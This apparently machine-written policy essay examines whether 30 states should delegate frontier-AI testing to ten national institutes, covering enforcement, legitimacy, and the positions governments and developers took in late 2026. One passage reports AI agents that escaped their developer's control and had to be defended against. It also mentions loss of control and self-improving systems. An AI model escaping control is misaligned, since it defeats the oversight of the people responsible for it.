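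The majority got the findings accepted and imposed a consequence by moving the decision to a body without a veto, but Syria began to cooperate seriously only after its government fell in December 2024. Members of the AI body could expect their votes to have a similarly limited effect on a determined host state, though a company that depends on foreign customers may comply sooner than a government fighting a civil war.

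The 30 could make acceptance harder to block by adapting a rule from the WTO, whose members adopt a dispute panel's report unless they all agree to reject it. A finding supported by two institutes, at least one of them from outside the developer's home country, would stand unless two thirds of the members other than the host state rejected it within 14 days. The host state could publish its objections but could not vote. It could still obstruct the process itself, as the United States did when it began blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body in 2017. Since December 2019 that body has had too few judges to hear cases, although countries that lose disputes can still appeal to it.

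After the members accept a finding, the host state should have a short period to act first, perhaps 30 days, since it has the most direct control over the developer. If it did nothing, every other member could carry out a measure promised in the mandate, such as suspending government purchases of the model. The EU could open its own case. Acting together matters because a small state that acted alone would be easy to punish.

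Enforcement could provoke retaliation from a developer's host state. Bloomberg notes that the planned EU investigations could escalate tensions with Washington, and President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". In the compliance model, a powerful host state protects its company by lowering q, the chance of action. If fear of American tariffs reduced q from 0.2 to 0.1, the developer in the earlier example would refuse the test, even with the same rules and the same size of penalty.

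Some measures need no cooperation from the host state. The 30 can tell their hospitals which systems are at risk, help them install fixes, and limit what the model can reach on public networks. They should prepare these steps before a test begins, because they may have to take them while still arguing about whether to punish anyone.

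## Legitimacy: the case for delegated evaluation and the case against it

A hospital director in one of the 20 states outside the group gets a notice to disconnect a popular AI model because ten foreign institutes have found it dangerous. The director may reasonably ask why their judgment should count. The legal answer is that the 30 members followed their own rules when they gave the institutes this task. Another answer is that most governments and citizens trust the institutes. A third is that the institutes deserve that trust, whether or not people actually trust them.

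An arrangement can have one of these without the others. The 30 could lawfully appoint ten institutes that most people regard as a front for American companies. The public could trust institutes that hide bad results. A laboratory with no mandate could do careful work that deserves more attention than it gets.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish "sociological" legitimacy, which is public acceptance, from "normative" legitimacy, which is the moral right to rule, and they propose a standard for the second. In their view, an institution has this right when it is justified in making rules and people have a reason to follow them that does not depend on the merits of each rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow even one that seems pointless.

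The ten make no rules, but the hospital director similarly needs a reason to act on a finding without repeating the test. If the 30 members have agreed that such findings lead to purchasing bans, they and the ten together come close to ruling. The standard therefore fits the whole arrangement better than it fits the ten alone.

### Why the members' consent is not enough

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the agreement of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments violate their own people's rights, so they have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state to agree would also give tyrannies a veto over useful institutions.

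The consent of democracies counts for more than that of other states, but it doesn't fully establish an international body's legitimacy. Weak states may have little real choice, as when staying out of the WTO would harm them too much. Officials make many decisions that voters never see, and an international body moves decisions even further from voters. Democratic governments also tend to neglect foreigners, who can't vote them out.

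All of this applies to the 30 states. If the ten are the only source of serious tests, a small member has little real choice about voting for the mandate. Its citizens elect a government, the government sends an ambassador, the ambassador votes for a mandate, and an evaluator interprets that mandate when choosing prompts. Nobody in that chain represents a country outside the body. A world democracy might solve this last problem, but Buchanan and Keohane see neither the political structure nor the shared public life it would need.

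### Buchanan and Keohane's standard applied to the 30 states

They propose a combination of conditions instead. An institution does not have to meet each one perfectly, but the more of them it meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

| Condition | What it requires | The 30-state arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democratic states continue to agree to it | Met while most democratic members support renewal |
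| Minimal moral acceptability | It does not persist in violating basic human rights | Probably met |
| Comparative benefit | No feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of switching | Probably met for now |
| Integrity | Its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and goals | Unknown until the ten test models from their own countries |
| Usable information | Those who hold it to account get what they need to judge it | Met if the reporting duty works |
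| Openness to challenge | Outsiders can dispute its goals and whom it answers to | The weakest point |

The mandate's expiry date helps with the first condition, because Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind an institution. But a lawful renewal could still fail that condition. Suppose 22 of the 30 members are democracies. If eight of them and all eight other members vote to renew, the mandate gets the 16 votes it needs, although 14 of the 22 democracies have not supported it. The members could hardly write the condition into their voting rules, since they would have to agree on which of them are democracies, but critics could fairly object to such a renewal.

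One accidental break-in at a clinic would not make the arrangement morally unacceptable in this sense. Repeated break-ins without compensation might.

Comparative benefit depends on what else is available. A UN agency with its own testers might serve the members better, but none exists and building one would take years. The ten could therefore meet this condition today and fail it in 2030 only because a better alternative had become available.

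On integrity, Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The ten would do something similar if they applied the 50% threshold strictly to Chinese models and kept finding American ones inconclusive. Members could watch for this by comparing how the ten classify domestic and foreign models with similar scores.

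Openness is harder to achieve. A patients' group might argue that the ten should test medical advice, or a government outside the body might argue that they should answer to it too. Neither can make a good case without knowing what the ten test and what they leave out. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller whose refusal to let a mechanic look at the car gives the buyer reason to assume the worst. The ten would have a better excuse than the seller for withholding a working attack, but not the list of languages they tested.

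In fields such as human rights and the environment, many independent groups collect information, and officials can't predict which piece will embarrass them. Buchanan and Keohane count on this uncertainty to discourage bad behaviour. The ten would face less of it, because few organisations outside governments and AI companies can examine a frontier model. The 30 could increase outside scrutiny by letting some universities and nonprofits read the less dangerous logs.

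Lefkowitz (2016) sets a lower standard in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, arguing that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of a free and fair agreement. By that standard, reliable warnings would give the ten some claim to the hospital director's compliance from the start. This seems right for a warning that costs little to follow, but a ban that costs a health service millions probably needs to meet the more demanding conditions.

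### What governments wanted in late 2026

Governments' public statements partly show whether they would accept such a group. In the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The speakers disagreed about what to do about AI.

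The United States was the most hostile to international control. At the Security Council on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also rejected a global regulator and told other governments to legislate for their own people, as the United States would for its own. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices and help countries build their own expertise (quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

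That leaves a little room for delegated testing. Kratsios listed testing with the leading laboratories among his government's achievements, so Washington might tolerate ten institutes that pool their methods and send results to other states. A mandate with thresholds and purchasing bans would look much more like the governance he warned against. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a 2025 piece from the think tank CSIS, traces the American position partly to a fear that international bodies would slow innovation and give China influence. The administration would rather set standards by persuading other countries to adopt American technology.

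China prefers to govern AI through the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* also reports that he attacked the idea of an "us-versus-them clique" in technology, apparently meaning the United States and its partners. CSIS sees self-interest in China's position as well, because rules that need worldwide consensus would dilute American influence. But Fu's complaint would appeal to many countries that have no AI industry, and a group of American allies would fit his description rather well.

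Other supporters of a UN role disagree about what it should be. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 和 谭, 2026) reports that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and strengthen oversight. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue between governments to be based on consensus.

Britain is working mainly through the G20. In a speech to the UN Security Council, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband called for rigorous testing, more government insight into what companies are doing, and "a single set of global principles and standards". On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need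 to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public and is kept from people who would misuse it.

Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. This could help them a good deal, but Britain would provide it on its own terms, not under a mandate that they could revoke. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Chris Elmore, a foreign office minister, said the government would set out its full G20 priorities after that summit (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

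At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times. He had already given his farewell address to the General Assembly, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The deadline also favors delegation on practical grounds, whether or not he intended that, because the UN could not recruit and train its own testers by then.

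### What the companies asked for

On 21 September OpenAI called for the United States to lead an international coalition to coordinate AI standards (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). Two days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for common ways to measure models' capabilities and assess their risks. He also wanted systems for reporting incidents quickly and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities.

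Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) also lists proposals for evaluation systems that would let states assess models and verify commitments, and for common testing standards with a system for notifying others of serious incidents.

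The 30 states could use most of this. But these proposals leave open who would do the testing and what would happen after a bad result, and the answers to those questions are the most likely to cost the companies money.

Both companies also stand to gain from common standards. One international test would be cheaper than a dozen national ones, and a good result from a respected group would reassure customers. Large developers can also afford tests that small rivals can't. A $20 million test would cost 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $200 million. OpenAI would probably also have more influence over a coalition led from Washington than over one led by the General Assembly.

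Smaller companies have interests too. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that sharing full records of what AI agents do should perhaps be mandatory, and he recommended open-source tools. Mandatory sharing would burden OpenAI far more than Hugging Face, and open-source tools would help Hugging Face's business, though that doesn't make either idea a bad one.

Yoshua Bengio challenged the companies more directly in a speech quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He urged governments not to accept the claim that companies are trapped in a race, because the companies chose to run it. Governments that accept the claim may wait years for global standards before they demand anything. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security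 Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). The 30 could reasonably ask who would check that it had slowed down enough, and propose that the ten do it.

### The argument for delegation

The argument for entrusting the work to a small group has four premises:

1. Testing frontier models is urgent.
2. Only a few states and laboratories can do it.
3. A universal body would be slow, or powerful states would block it.
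4. A mandate, a reporting duty and a power of recall can restrain the few.

There is good evidence for the first. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) said it was highly uncertain about the pace of progress but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham said that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation on testing new models (Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026)).

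But if the danger is that close, governments might do better to act alone. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to license AI companies immediately and exclude any that can't meet basic safety requirements. One government could pass such a law while 30 were still arguing about a mandate. However, a licensing authority has to know whether a model is safe, and most of the 30 couldn't find out by themselves. Delegated tests would give their regulators results to act on. Urgency therefore supports starting with a short, narrow mandate, but not leaving out the power of recall to save time, because members that give up control in an emergency may not get it back.

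The second premise is true of only part of the work. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, a sum many of the 30 could not match. But the shortage of testers results partly from policy, since governments decide where to spend money and developers decide who gets access to their models. If the 30 send all their money and data to ten institutes, the other 20 states may still have no testers in five years. Kratsios's advice to build expertise at home makes sense here, whatever his motive. A small team in Nairobi can already test released models for mobile-money fraud, probably better than a team in London could. The members should entrust the ten only with work that the others can't yet do.

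The third premise faces a more awkward objection, because the United States opposes a global regulator and also has one of the leading testing centres. If deadlock at the UN justifies handing the work to a small group, the United States can help cause the deadlock and then join the group. Supporters of delegation can answer that knowing who caused the delay doesn't make people facing a dangerous model in 2027 any safer. That is true, but the 30 don't have to reward obstruction, and they could refuse to give any state a permanent place in the group.

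The UN is also less paralysed than the premise suggests. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could endorse a voluntary testing mandate by majority vote, though a great power can block compulsory testing. The premise is therefore a good reason not to wait for a world regulator, but a weaker reason not to seek the support of the whole UN membership.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Members of the wider body most need the power to recall the group of ten when it has become hard to replace, and they would have to judge it largely on information it provides. Supporters can reply that national institutes already test models and have no obligations to outsiders, so even weak restraints on the group would be an improvement.

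That reply leaves out what the ten would gain. With a mandate they would speak for 30 states, so a misleading report would do more damage than it does now. If the restraints then failed, the other 20 would have lent the ten their authority and got little in return. A cautious body could grant that authority in stages. During the first year, the ten's findings would be advisory. The findings would begin to trigger purchasing bans once the ten had met their reporting dates, passed the specialists' checks, and published at least one result that embarrassed one of their own governments.

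### The argument against delegation

Opponents can build their case from three premises:

1. The states able to test frontier models are home to the leading developers or are close allies of the states that are.
2. Their choice of tests reflects their own interests.
3. Arrangements that begin as temporary become permanent.

If these arguments are right, delegation would give the states already ahead a lasting advantage and let them present it as a service to everyone.

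The first premise is largely true, and those criticised say so openly. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain's institute was working "hand in glove with the United States and the leading labs". He presented this closeness as a strength, but a diplomat from India or Brazil might see it as a conflict of interest.

Allies do not always want the same thing, however, as the White House showed in September when it asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. British hospitals and banks also use American models, so Britain has a good reason to look for their faults. Requiring a second signature from an institute outside the developer's home country would catch crude favouritism. It would do less about a bias that all ten share, such as treating American models as normal and Chinese ones as suspect. To counter that bias, the members would need institutes from countries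 that don't share it.

A remark by Delangue illustrates the second premise. He told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself against OpenAI's escaped agents with a Chinese model because that model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. An evaluator who counted only how often a model refuses cyber requests would have marked it down for the lack of restrictions that made it useful. American developers have worked hard on refusals, so a test built around them would tend to favour their products, even if nobody intended this.

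A group of rich states could also slant the broad agenda by spending its whole budget on misuse and loss of control, the two main risks Amodei named. Other concerns could be neglected. In September, Guterres listed deepening inequality as an existential threat, along with runaway AI and the climate crisis, and developing countries at the UN have pressed for help with computing infrastructure and skills.

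Part of the answer is that poorer states have reason to share those concerns. An engineered pathogen would reach them too, and their hospitals would be less able to cope. Any tester, including a UN agency, also has to make choices, and under a mandate the 30 would at least make the main ones by a recorded vote. They could not vote on every detail, such as whether a refusal counts as a success. The ten should therefore publish the scoring rules for each type of test in advance, so that a government or company that finds them slanted can object before they are used.

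History supports the third premise. The WHO's influenza network relied on a few laboratories for decades before Indonesia withheld its samples and forced a negotiation. The World Bank's history suggests one reason such arrangements last. As Buchanan and Keohane note, the Bank answered mainly to its largest donors, who had little reason to change a system that suited them.

An expiry date forces a vote, but by then regulators may have written the ten's threshold into national law, and developers may have planned their releases around the ten's visits. India and South Africa raised a similar concern at the WTO when they objected to groups that wrote rules first and sought everyone's approval afterwards. The 30 could require two of the ten places to go to new institutes at each renewal, and open them to any member's institute that passes the entrance exam. With a renewal every two years, this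 would replace the whole group over ten years while keeping most of its experience at each renewal. It would work only if enough other institutes became good enough to join, which is another reason to pay for training in the other 20 members.

### Three possible groups

Both arguments depend heavily on which states are in the group. Three versions show how much this matters:

| Group | Access to unreleased models | Trust outside the group | Could the 30 recall it? |
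|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies | Good for American models, poor for Chinese ones | High among allies, low elsewhere | On paper, but Washington could still control access |
| The United States and China | Potentially the best | High for findings that both support | Hardly |
| Middle powers without either | Poor, except where a law or contract provides it | Probably the broadest | Yes, if others can take over |

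A group of the United States and its allies would be the easiest to start. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June a senior American official, Jacob Helberg, promoted partnerships among free-market economies as an alternative to a global framework. OpenAI's proposed coalition would also fit this version. The group would have most of the best testers, so the first two premises for delegation would hold. But opponents of delegation have most reason to fear this version. Chinese developers would be unlikely to show the group their unreleased models, and a warning about a Chinese model would sound like trade policy in countries that use such models because they are cheap. The group might serve its members well, but it would have a poor claim to speak for anyone else and should not do so without independent checks from countries outside the alliance.

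The United States and China together could in principle reach nearly all the leading developers. A warning that both supported would be hard to dismiss, because rivals have little reason to invent the same danger. Suppose each country's institute detects 80% of dangerous abilities and raises a false alarm about 5% of safe models, and their errors are independent. If the wider body acts only when both institutes report a danger, it catches 64% of the dangers (0.8 × 0.8) and acts wrongly on 0.25% of safe models. If one report is enough, it catches 96% but acts wrongly on nearly 10% of safe models. It could issue a warning after one report and impose a ban only after two.

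This works only if both institutes report honestly. If neither government will support a finding against its own company, no American or Chinese model will get two reports. The other 28 states could do little about it, since the two could ignore a recall and no replacement would have the same access. The two governments might also agree on something the others would dislike, such as keeping the most capable models to themselves. Altman told the Council that no one country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everybody else, and it would be little better if two countries did so.

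This version is also the least realistic for now. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September falls far short of joint testing, although a shared definition of a serious incident would be a useful start.

A group of middle powers, such as Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, could more easily convince other countries that it was not simply serving Washington or Beijing. No member would dominate, so recall would be more credible. The group would not be neutral, since several members are American allies and France has Mistral, but its interests are more mixed than those of the first group.

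Their weakness is access. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, drawing on a Politico report, quotes a person familiar with Britain's plans as saying a successful compact would be a huge victory for the middle powers. It also says Burnham will need approval from the United States and China. Another source compared the approach to a "coalition of the willing", and Politico noted that the coalition of that name for Ukraine had spent nearly two years on a post-war security plan that does not yet exist.

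Without American or Chinese cooperation, middle powers could still test released models in many languages, examine open-weight models in depth, and investigate incidents. This work would be useful because most people are exposed to released models. But it would not cover the systems that worried Burnham most, which could begin to improve themselves inside a company long before anyone outside it could use them.

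The 30 countries could give the first mandate to middle powers and limit it to released models. They could then offer places to the American and Chinese institutes on the same terms as everyone else, including the rules on second signatures and recall. An institute that wanted its findings to count in all 30 would have some reason to accept, but its government would have to decide whether that was worth letting foreigners check its work.
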